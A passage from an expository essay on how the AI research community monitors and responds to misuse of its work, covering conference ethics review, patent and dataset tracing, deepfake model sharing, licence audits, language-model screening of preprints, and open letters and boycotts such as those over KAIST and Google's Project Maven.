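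NeurIPS has made its written penalties harsher, but it treats even rejection as a chance to improve. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, the chairs write that when papers were rejected for gross violations in the past, their authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to resubmit. The conference doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects people from mistaken accusations, but it also keeps later reviewers and the public from learning about justified ones.

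### Making authors describe the harm

A different approach is to make every author write about possible harm, whether or not a reviewer objects. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2018) proposed that reviewers require papers and grant applications to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Computer scientists already advertised the benefits of their work, so in practice this meant adding the harms, with evidence. As a first test of what was "reasonable", the proposal suggested including any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

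Hecht and colleagues wanted conferences to publish finished papers even if they were harmful. If a project seemed likely to do more harm than good, they wanted its authors to describe technologies or policies that could make the benefits outweigh the harms. If the authors could not make that case, grant reviewers should be very critical of the proposal. A researcher who kept choosing antisocial projects would fare as badly as a plagiarist in hiring, tenure and promotion. Publishing harmful papers keeps the work visible to people monitoring misuse, but it also spreads the method.

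In 2020, NeurIPS adopted the milder half of the idea by requiring impact statements. Ashurst and colleagues found that the statements averaged 169 words. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse in detail. Across the statements, the word "privacy" appeared 403 times and "surveillance" 79 times. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

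NeurIPS switched to a checklist the next year because authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility, and it would not reject a paper for leaving out negative impacts. Liu and colleagues found such a discussion in only 32.9% of the papers from 2021, whereas about 90% of authors had made some attempt the year before. (The search relied on key phrases such as "societal impact", though a check of a dozen of the remaining papers found nothing it had missed.)

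The team then read 231 of the statements closely. Although authors now had instructions to write specifically about harm, 36% of the statements discussed benefits. In 26 statements, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 5 they had carried one out. Many attributed the danger to someone else, such as a malicious user or whoever applied the method. One group of authors warned that their algorithm could help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them. They wrote that "it should be ensured" that nobody could use it harmfully, but didn't say who should ensure this.

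Hecht and colleagues had expected some boilerplate and thought it better than silence. That seems right, since even a brief warning can alert a policymaker or another researcher. But Prunkl and colleagues point out that a statement that plays down the risks can give authors and readers a false sense of security.

### Who can judge distant harms?

Prunkl and colleagues also explain the main objection to the whole approach, which is that computer scientists lack the expertise. A single machine learning technique can have many applications. Predicting their effects on society is hard even for the social scientists and ethicists who specialise in it, and few technical researchers have any training in the subject. Asking them to predict these effects in a few paragraphs may suggest that the task is easy.

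A British research funder's experiment supports this worry. The funder asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list any environmental, health, societal or ethical risks. Most listed relatively minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their depth". The few who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

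Hecht and colleagues answer that researchers already make predictions of this kind whenever they promise benefits in a grant application. If the future is too uncertain to discuss harms, it is too uncertain to promise benefits. They also think many harms are easy to foresee. For example, people could tell years in advance that self-driving vehicles might put drivers out of work.

This reply is convincing for papers with an obvious application. A reviewer needs no training in sociology to see how a government could misuse a system that recognises ethnicity from faces. The reply is much weaker for general methods. An honest statement about a faster training algorithm would have to cover nearly everything that people do with AI, and a reviewer could hardly judge whether it was right. Outside experts can help with the cases in between, but they may need the authors to explain what the method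 makes possible.

### Three proposed remedies

Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, because authors ignore criticism they see as a misunderstanding. One of their interviewees discounted a reviewer for objecting to text that was no longer in the paper. Luccioni and colleagues reported that participants at NeurIPS in 2022 similarly asked for more detailed categories for assigning ethics reviewers. Closer matching would take few resources and might make the criticism more persuasive, but authors would still have little reason to keep a promise after their paper is rejected.

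Their most important proposal addresses that problem by requiring authors who resubmit a paper to tell the new conference, in confidence, what kind of ethics flag it had received and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the paper afresh. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier reviews or scores, or learn where the authors had submitted the paper before, so an old flag would be less likely to prejudice them.

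Parts of this system already exist. ACL Rolling Review asks authors who resubmit a paper to link to the previous submission and provide a copy. The conference also receives flags from Rolling Review, and ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* instructs the 2025 chairs to screen flagged submissions, ideally within 48 hours. But this works within one organisation, and NeurIPS doesn't receive the history of a paper that was previously submitted to ACL.

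Organisations can also share information with each other. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) allows the conference to share submissions, authors' names and reviewers' comments with ICLR, ICML and the reviewing platform OpenReview through a secure server, to catch collusion and other research misconduct. Under the NeurIPS handbook for 2026, penalties for breaking the Code of Ethics can include giving offenders' identities to other conferences. Neither rule covers ordinary ethics flags, but extending them to do so looks more like a policy choice than a technical challenge.

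The workload would be manageable. If the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR in 2026 were rejected or withdrawn at the average rate for the whole period, about 820 of them were. About 165 volunteers could read all of these once if each read five, the most that NeurIPS asks of an ethics reviewer. Mistaken flags are a bigger problem. At the 2021 NeurIPS rate, no ethics reviewer would support the flag on nearly 300 of those papers. Conferences could avoid most of this problem by passing on only the concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed.

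Disclosure would still depend on authors' honesty unless conferences compared their records, which can take a lot of reading, as Nishi and colleagues' search showed. It also would not affect preprints or authors who turn to a journal outside the arrangement.

Ethics review before research begins could prevent harm that reviewers can only criticise afterwards. The NAACL chairs concluded from their own experience that a conference committee is the wrong group to make these decisions once a study is complete. They wanted IRBs to do most of the reviewing and universities' legal departments to check data use, and they suggested a standing board for authors whose institutions have neither. Nishi and colleagues would go further and require an early ethics submission before authors could submit the full paper.

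IRBs, however, are poorly suited to monitoring misuse. Prunkl and colleagues note that these boards examine a study's direct effects on its human subjects and pay less attention to what others might do with the results. IRB decisions also vary widely. Funders do consider wider effects at an early stage, but they mostly ask about benefits on their forms. Neither IRBs nor funders therefore provide the early examination of wider harms that monitoring misuse would require. Luccioni and colleagues mention that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford have started internal ethics reviews that influence project approval, and these reviews come closer to providing it.

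An early review would probably help most with researchers who hadn't thought about misuse, since they could still choose a different dataset or restrict access to the model. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because the reviewers would have to rely on the team's own plan. Researchers building a tool to track protesters could describe it as a study of crowd safety.

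## What can be found by searching papers, patents and released models?

Once a paper, dataset or model is public, outsiders can look for evidence of how others use it. They don't need the authors' cooperation and can start years after a conference has made its decision. They can also examine a whole field at once, whereas a reviewer sees only a handful of papers.

### Five kinds of evidence

An investigator tracing how a paper has been used usually begins with the later papers that cite it. Patents also cite research, and they normally describe what an invention is for. To trace a dataset, an investigator can search papers for its name. For a model, they can check its download count, search public code for programs that load it, and compare its licence with those of anything built on it.

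| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in papers | Researchers who built on the work | Users who publish nothing |
| Citations in patents | Products that someone hopes to sell | Secret projects, and whether anyone built the product |
| Mentions of a dataset | Research that used the data | Renamed copies, and models trained on the data |
| Downloads and public code | A model's popularity, and some of the software built on it | What people do with the model on their own computers |
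| Licences | What the makers allowed | Whether anyone obeyed |

Even a search for a dataset's name can fail. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan looked at how researchers store and cite 38 datasets of images of people. None had a permanent identifier, and five had no name. In 42 of 446 cases (9%), the team could not work out which dataset a citation referred to, and in about 50 more it was difficult to tell.

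### Computer vision and surveillance patents

In 2025 *Nature* published a study that used patents to trace where computer vision research ends up. An earlier version, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), explains the method in detail. The researchers took roughly 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's most influential conference, and used an existing database of links between research and patents to find the patents citing them. Manual checks showed that over 99% of the database's links were correct but that it lacked about 22% of the real ones.

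Six people with backgrounds inside and outside computer vision read 100 of the papers, together with 100 patents that cited them, and recorded what kind of data each technology extracted. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Most of these concerned human bodies or body parts such as faces (71% of the papers and 65% of the patents). Others concerned "human spaces" such as homes, offices and streets. Only one paper and one patent dealt exclusively with non-human data. The sample came from papers that patents had cited, so it doesn't represent computer vision as a whole.

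For the full collection, the team counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of 57 keywords and phrases. Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that patents had cited, 50% (about 332) were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers (about 1,838), so the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

Most of the increase comes from growth in the number of papers that patents cite. If the share of these papers linked to surveillance patents had stayed at 50%, the number of linked papers would still have risen 3.5-fold. The change in the share accounts for the rest.

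The share is hard to interpret because a paper qualifies if any patent citing it does. The team found more than 11,000 surveillance patents, roughly half of the total. If half of all patents contained a listed word by chance, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50% chance of qualifying, and a paper cited by three would have an 87.5% chance. An influential paper would therefore almost always qualify. Some of the rise from 50% to 79% could be because newer papers are each cited by more patents, although older papers have had more time to be cited.

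The list of words is also very broad. It includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street", "recommend" and "pedestrian", so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would probably count. Kalluri and colleagues tested each word on ten randomly chosen patents and dropped the unreliable ones, such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. But ten patents is a small sample. A word that is wrong about a quarter of the time would still have a 5% chance of being right in all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

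Keyword searches can also miss papers and patents that don't mention people. One paper the team read said it would use "objects" for human body parts as well as for things. Another claimed to improve object classification and never mentioned humans except in tiny print in its first figure, which listed "person" and "person sitting" among the categories. A third, about finding the important regions of an image, used pictures of people walking on a sidewalk.

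Kalluri and colleagues call this obfuscating language. That may be unfair to some of the researchers, since "object" is a technical term in computer vision for anything a system can detect. But the human subjects are equally hard to find in a search, whether or not anyone meant to hide them.

The study's most important claim is that surveillance is normal in the field, not the work of a few offenders. Kalluri and colleagues examined every institution, country and subfield with at least ten papers that patents had cited. In 74% of the institutions, 83% of the countries and 69% of the subfields, surveillance patents had cited most of those papers. These subfields included some with no obvious connection to people, such as computer graphics. In Trinity College Dublin's announcement, team member Abeba Birhane described the result as "pervasive and normalised surveillance" and named Microsoft,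 Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the three institutions producing the most.

### Does enabling surveillance count as misuse?

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. They draw on a long tradition in surveillance studies, which holds that the mere possibility of being watched makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. On this view, a technology can do harm before anyone has used it against a particular person. They also point out that nobody can dismiss their findings as unforeseen misuse by strangers, because they studied what researchers and inventors wrote about their own work. This is a good reply for the 200 documents they read, but a weaker one for the keyword count, because an inventor doesn't acknowledge surveillance just by writing "office" or "hand".

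A narrower definition gives a very different result. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a CSET brief, looked for six tasks: recognising faces, re-identifying a person across cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. They found them in about 14,000 of 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%. The share hardly changed over the five years. It was 4% in the United States and 6% in China in 2019, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

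The figures of 79% and 5.5% are compatible because they measure different things. Kalluri and colleagues considered only papers that patents had cited, and asked whether a citing patent mentions people or places. Acharya and colleagues also included papers that no patent had cited, and asked whether the paper itself addresses a surveillance task. Acharya and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative because they excluded general techniques such as removing noise from images, which could improve security footage or wedding photos.

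Neither figure measures misuse, which requires a harmful purpose. A system that recognises the same person on several cameras could help station staff find a lost child or help a government follow a dissident. A company may also patent a product and never build it. To identify misuse, an investigator would need to know who bought the system and what they did with it, which citations don't show.

The study is still useful for deciding what to monitor. If ordinary research contributes to surveillance, a search for a few bad laboratories will miss most of that contribution, and changing what the field rewards might achieve more than accusing individuals. But a count of patents doesn't measure how much harm each use causes. One contract with a repressive security service could do more harm than a thousand patents for phone cameras.

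Patents are also published well after the papers they build on. Kalluri and colleagues cite an estimated lag of three to four years, and for this reason they left papers from 2018 and 2019 out of their analysis of trends over time. A patent search in 2026 would therefore find few patents that build on research published after 2022.

### Withdrawn datasets

Withdrawn datasets avoid some of these problems, because any new use of them is at least questionable. Peng and colleagues studied two in detail: MS-Celeb-1M, a set of celebrity face images, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. Their creators took both down in April 2019, after Harvey and LaPlace investigated the datasets and criticised how the images were collected and how others used them.

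The team read a 20% sample of the papers citing the two datasets or their derivatives. In papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M. Multiplying by five suggests about 365 and 270 uses in that year alone. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported in a blog post about the research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, that at least 135 papers used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal. Many appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences, so reviewers failed to stop them.

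Most of the later use involved derivatives. The team identified 41 derivatives of these two datasets and a third. Of these, 21 made a new application possible, such as recognising people who wear masks. Seven added new labels to the images, including gender in four cases and race or ethnicity in three. Someone who downloads a derivative may never learn that its images came from a withdrawn dataset.

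Some of the continued use was probably innocent, because the creators didn't clearly tell people to stop. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for violating the university ethics board's rules, but not through any official channel. Both datasets' web pages stopped working, so users had nowhere to find an explanation.

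Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using the dataset in December 2022. But its initial search for the dataset's name on GitHub turned up no machine-learning systems, and it found the four only with the help of Google. The lower number may reflect a real decline or just a less thorough search.

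Someone has to notice a problem with a dataset before anyone can withdraw it, and this can take more than a decade. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, tests whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. In 2010 the best systems were right 84.5% of the time, too poor for most commercial purposes. By 2021 they had reached 99.9%, and companies used the test to advertise their products. On the dataset's website, 3 of the 38 results from before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 from after 2016. A warning against relying on the dataset to verify commercial systems appeared there in 2019, twelve years after the dataset's release. Nobody could have discovered this misuse in 2007, because the technology wasn't yet good enough for it to happen.

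ImageNet, a very influential image collection, had been public for nearly a decade when researchers drew attention in 2019 to racist and misogynistic labels on its pictures of people. Anyone could have read those labels from the start. Peng and colleagues suggest that the discovery took so long because public concern was weaker in the early years and academics had fewer places to publish criticism. Even when data is public, researchers need some reason to spend months examining other people's work.

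Critics examined the LAION collections sooner, but they didn't find everything. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reported pornography and misogynistic material in LAION-400M. Despite this warning, the makers went on to publish LAION-5B, a far larger collection with worse content. Thiel found illegal images in it more than two years after the critique and long after the dataset's release.

*Multimodal datasets* also objects to withdrawing a dataset as a remedy, because this makes the dataset harder for researchers to examine. That argument can't justify distributing illegal images, but it has some merit in other cases. After a dataset is taken off its official page, people who kept a copy can keep using it, while a new critic may struggle to get one.

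### Image models that imitate real people

People who release an altered model often advertise what it is for. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched for variants of open-weight image models that users had trained to produce deepfakes (realistic fake images) of a particular person. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women.

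The first of these models appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight model that was easier to adapt. By December, users were adding almost 2,400 models a month. The makers of an open-weight model may therefore have almost no time to react before others start to misuse it.

These models come much closer to misuse than a paper on recognising objects. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented, and some were not public figures. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. But the team didn't generate any images, and nobody can tell from download counts how many pictures people made or what they showed. Almost 5,000 of the models were tagged "sexy" and only 77 "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to be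 vague. The search also missed models shared privately.

Much of the activity came from a small group. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a celebrity model, one had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only one. Hawkins and colleagues suggested that websites could slow the spread by banning the most active uploaders. That would probably help, but it would not affect the users who had uploaded only one model.

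In May 2025 Civitai banned all models made to imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site was under pressure from payment processors and also cited new laws. Researchers and journalists had documented the problem, but the payment processors could threaten Civitai's income.

The ban removed at least 50,000 models from the site. Users had saved copies, however, and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the copies meaningless names, so a search for a celebrity would no longer find them. 404 Media's reporter could identify them partly because two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had kept a list of the deleted models. Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 deepfake models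 in their sample from Hugging Face in 2024, so an investigator who repeated their search by name might wrongly conclude that little had changed.

Demand continued as well. Biometric Update, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that users' requests for deepfakes were still visible on Civitai after the ban.

### Licences that don't travel with the model

Some developers try to prevent misuse through licences. Responsible AI licences, for example, can forbid people to use a model for surveillance or to generate misinformation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found such licences on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face, and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%.

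These restrictions rarely reach the software that people build with the models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of popular models with those of the GitHub projects that use them in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. In 35.5% of cases, developers had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, which allows almost any use. They had kept licences written for machine learning, which typically limit how a model can be used, in only 0.4% of cases. Developers can choose a different licence for their own code, but they usually also have to include the model's terms. The team scanned each project for every licence file, so they should have found most of the terms that developers included.

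Datasets lose their restrictions in a similar way. The terms of MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found that only 3 of the 21 repositories with models trained on it kept that condition. Even lawyers and software makers were unsure whether a dataset's licence applies to a model trained on it. One person in an online discussion wrote that nearly everyone assumes it doesn't, because the alternative would be "extremely inconvenient".

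Permissive licences have conditions too, mainly that people keep the licence text and credit the original makers. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether developers comply. They searched public code for the names of models and confirmed that the programs loaded them. Of the models with a permissive label, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Of the applications using models with complete documentation, only 5.75% kept the notice that credits the makers.

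These notices would help investigators identify the model behind an application, though they don't forbid any harmful use. Without them, an investigator has to read the code, which is possible only if the developer has published it. A company that sells a closed product can use a restricted model without leaving anything for outsiders to compare.

A missing licence is also weak evidence of misuse. A developer may delete a ban on surveillance while building something unrelated, or keep the ban and ignore it. The licence audits tracked what happened to the licence text, not whether anyone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. A restriction may still discourage careful companies and give the model's makers grounds for legal action if they discover a breach.

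### Screening by language model

The NeurIPS organisers used keywords to find submissions that reviewers had overlooked. A language model can also use the context in which a word appears. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025.

The team first searched preprints for terms from official lists of dangerous agents and regulated research, which left 2,361 preprints (4.5%). They gave the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which scored each preprint from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned dual-use research in general, three concerned pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five concerned unusually detailed practical information. The model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged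 preprints that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. If it flagged the other 1,361 at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or 1% of everything posted and about five a week. A small group of specialists could easily read that many. Human reviewers at NeurIPS flagged a larger share of submissions in 2021.

But it is far from certain that these were the right papers. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three runs agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual minimum is 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 fell short of 0.80 on every criterion and reached 0.67 on only eight of the 17, one of them after rounding. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33, on one of the criteria about practical information, the kind of information that may matter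 most to someone planning harm.

The choice of model made an even bigger difference. The average score was 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The second model would presumably have flagged far fewer preprints, and there is no way to tell from the study which model was more accurate, because no large group of human experts checked the scores. Even an alpha of 1 wouldn't show that the scores were right, because a model can make the same mistake three times.

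To check how the system scores irrelevant papers, the team ran it on 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword filter had excluded and 500 random preprints from a server that mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science. The first group averaged 0.020 and the second 0.001, so the system can tell papers about dangerous pathogens from papers about other subjects. These checks don't test the harder task of separating dangerous papers about pathogens from harmless ones. One flagged preprint investigated whether a bat virus could spread to people, which is a legitimate question for public health. Sharma and colleagues stress that a flag doesn't mean that a preprint is dangerous or that its authors were negligent.

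Coverage is just as uncertain. The model saw only titles and abstracts, but details someone could misuse are more likely to be in the methods section or supplementary files. The keyword filter also depends on official lists, which don't cover every new kind of risk. An author who expects the screening can write a bland abstract, much as some computer vision papers refer to people as objects.

Conferences that checked submissions for AI-written text in 2026 had an easier task than a community trying to monitor misuse of its research, because the text itself contains measurable signs of the breach. A paper on a dual-use method doesn't show how other people will use it years later.

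Automated screening has a clear advantage over searches of patents and downloads because a server could run it before posting a preprint. Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors could also declare dual-use content on a form when they submit, and that biosafety committees could use the screening scores to decide which projects to examine first. The committees would have to keep the scores confidential, since a ranking of the most worrying papers would also help anyone who wanted to misuse them.

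## Do open letters and boycotts stop projects?

Researchers who can't stop a worrying project themselves can publish a signed open letter about it. Journalists, funders and colleagues may then press for an answer.

The number of signatures matters because many researchers may dislike a project while each assumes that few others do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that one reason he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by staff of AI companies, was that it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people know about a concern and also know that others know. Speaking up or refusing to cooperate is then less risky for each researcher.

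A boycott adds a threat to withhold something the target needs. Suppose the target would lose *C* by giving in and *L* if the signers carried out the threat, which they would do with probability *p*. The target does better to give in if *p* × *L* > *C*. However, it will look for the smallest concession that satisfies the signers, which may be a promise rather than a change in the work.

This reasoning applies to letters about one named project, whose leaders can decide on their own whether to stop. When a letter appeals to a whole industry, each company can wait for the others to stop, and the first to stop may fall behind its competitors.

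### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018), an article in the *Korea Times*, described the partners as "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms".

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, to ask about the centre. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), which wants a treaty against such weapons, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister on 5 March and sent Shin a copy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, that as far as he knew, neither got a reply from KAIST. After two weeks, Walsh proposed a boycott.

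More than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced the boycott on 4 April. They included Russell and two pioneers of modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reprints their letter in full. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any project involving it until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

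KAIST responded within hours, according to the Taipei Times. Shin said the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" and promised not to do research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Walsh consulted the other signers, and on 9 April they called off the boycott. By then the boycott had 56 signers, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

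The signers chose their threat well, because a university with international ambitions needs foreign collaborators. KAIST had 60 professors working in AI, according to the background notes to Walsh's *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). The signers risked little, since KAIST did not employ them and they could work with other universities.

Crowder (2018) reports that Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, found it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory. Jun had reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part in the centre. Even if all 25 were AI professors, the boycott would have affected at least 35 others who had no part in the centre. That seems unfair to them, but a narrower boycott would probably have failed, because a military laboratory can manage without foreign visitors.

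### Was there a weapons project to stop?

Jun's article described both autonomous weapons in general and the new centre. The general passages mentioned missiles, submarines and armed quadcopters (small drones with four rotors). According to a Hanwha official, the centre's four priorities were a command system, navigation for uncrewed submarines, an aviation training system and object tracking. None of these is by itself a weapon that selects human targets.

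Some readers seem to have confused Jun's description of AI arms with the description of the centre's work. The press release that ended the boycott referred to a reported KAIST plan for weapons that would "search for and eliminate targets without human control", a phrase Jun had used to define AI arms. Times Higher Education similarly wrote that Korean media had linked the centre to armed quadcopters, which Jun had mentioned only as an example of what such weapons might include.

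The signers also accused Hanwha of making cluster munitions. An international convention bans these weapons, but South Korea has not joined it. Hanwha Systems replied that its parent company made the munitions.

Still, the researchers had good reason to be suspicious. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reported that the partners' own press release in February had said they were entering the competition for autonomous arms. Hanwha Systems' chief executive had also spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". After the boycott began, KAIST described Hanwha as an "IT firm" and removed the news of the opening ceremony from its website.

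The boycott probably cleared up a misleading impression without ending any work that KAIST had planned. The day after the announcement, KAIST said it would continue both its cooperation with Hanwha and its defence research. This broke no promise, because the signers had asked for an assurance, not for the centre to close. If KAIST never intended to build autonomous weapons, the main accusation was a false alarm, but it did little harm, and KAIST could have prevented it by answering Walsh's first letter.

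### A promise nobody could check

Shin's pledge gave outsiders no right to inspect the centre and did not define "meaningful human control". Walsh asked how anyone could keep control of an uncrewed submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate. Object tracking has both civilian and military uses, so outsiders could not tell from the software alone what it was for. The university's pledge also did not cover Hanwha's own laboratories, where the company could add the part that selects targets.

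Russell told Hsu that the pledge was the best result the signers could have hoped for, short of KAIST abandoning the contract. Many signers thought they would have to watch the university's work to see whether it kept the pledge. But they could see only what KAIST chose to publish, and they had already withdrawn their boycott threat.

KAIST kept working with the Hanwha group. In July 2023 it opened a centre with another group company, Hanwha Aerospace, to develop off-road autonomous driving for military use, as reported in KED Global's *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*. The vehicles are meant to find their own way across rough ground without prior information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. The project does not clearly break the 2018 pledge, because steering is not the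 same as choosing targets, but an outsider can't tell whether an armed version would break it.

### Google and the Pentagon

Google's employees had more power over their target than Walsh's group did, because the company needed them to build its products. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. In a letter, staff asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 had signed it when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and the number later passed 4,000.

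Google called its work on Maven "non-offensive" and at first defended the contract. By May, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), some employees had resigned and more than 200 academics had signed a supporting letter. Google then decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles in which it pledged not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025).

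Google's staff won a bigger concession than the KAIST signers, since Google gave up actual work. But they did not stop Maven. The Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including Palantir, because one supplier's refusal ends a project only if nobody else can do the work.

Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In 2026 it negotiated a deal to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter against classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on isolated networks. The letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, but Google kept the deal.

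*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) explains that employees had less leverage than in 2018. Layoffs had made them easier to replace. Google had shut down the social network and many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise, and some staff did not know about the deal.

Refusing would also have hurt Google more in 2026 than in 2018, when it only had to let a contract run out. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have left the work to Google's rivals. Google could also expect punishment, because when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

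After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's gave none. The louder protest may have helped, but OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

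### A paper, a chatbot and an experiment

Some objections come after most of the work is finished. In 2020 Harrisburg University announced software that it said could predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. On 23 June a group called the Coalition for Critical Technology published a letter asking Springer, which was expected to publish the paper about the software, to withdraw it. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when VentureBeat published *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. The signers argued that crime statistics reflect racial bias in policing and the courts, so a system trained on them would repeat that bias.

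Springer did not publish the paper. It said that the editor had decided on 16 June to reject it, a week before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have influenced the decision, though earlier criticism may have.

A 2022 statement condemning the deployment of the language model GPT-4chan also came too late to be the reason downloads were blocked. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, had trained the model on posts from an extremist section of the message board 4chan, then let it post thousands of messages there without telling users it was a machine. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hugging Face, which alone could close the download page, blocked access within days. Later that month, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised the statement, and about 360 people signed it. The signatories could still express a norm for the field.

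In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich caused a similar argument by secretly posting more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum, r/changemyview, to test how well AI could change people's opinions. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim. The team told the forum's moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication.

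The university at first warned the lead researcher but declined to stop the paper. Researchers elsewhere condemned the study, and Reddit threatened legal action. The team then agreed not to publish. This was a real concession, but the team had already deceived people. It is hard to know how much the academic criticism influenced the decision, given Reddit's threat.

### Appeals to the whole industry

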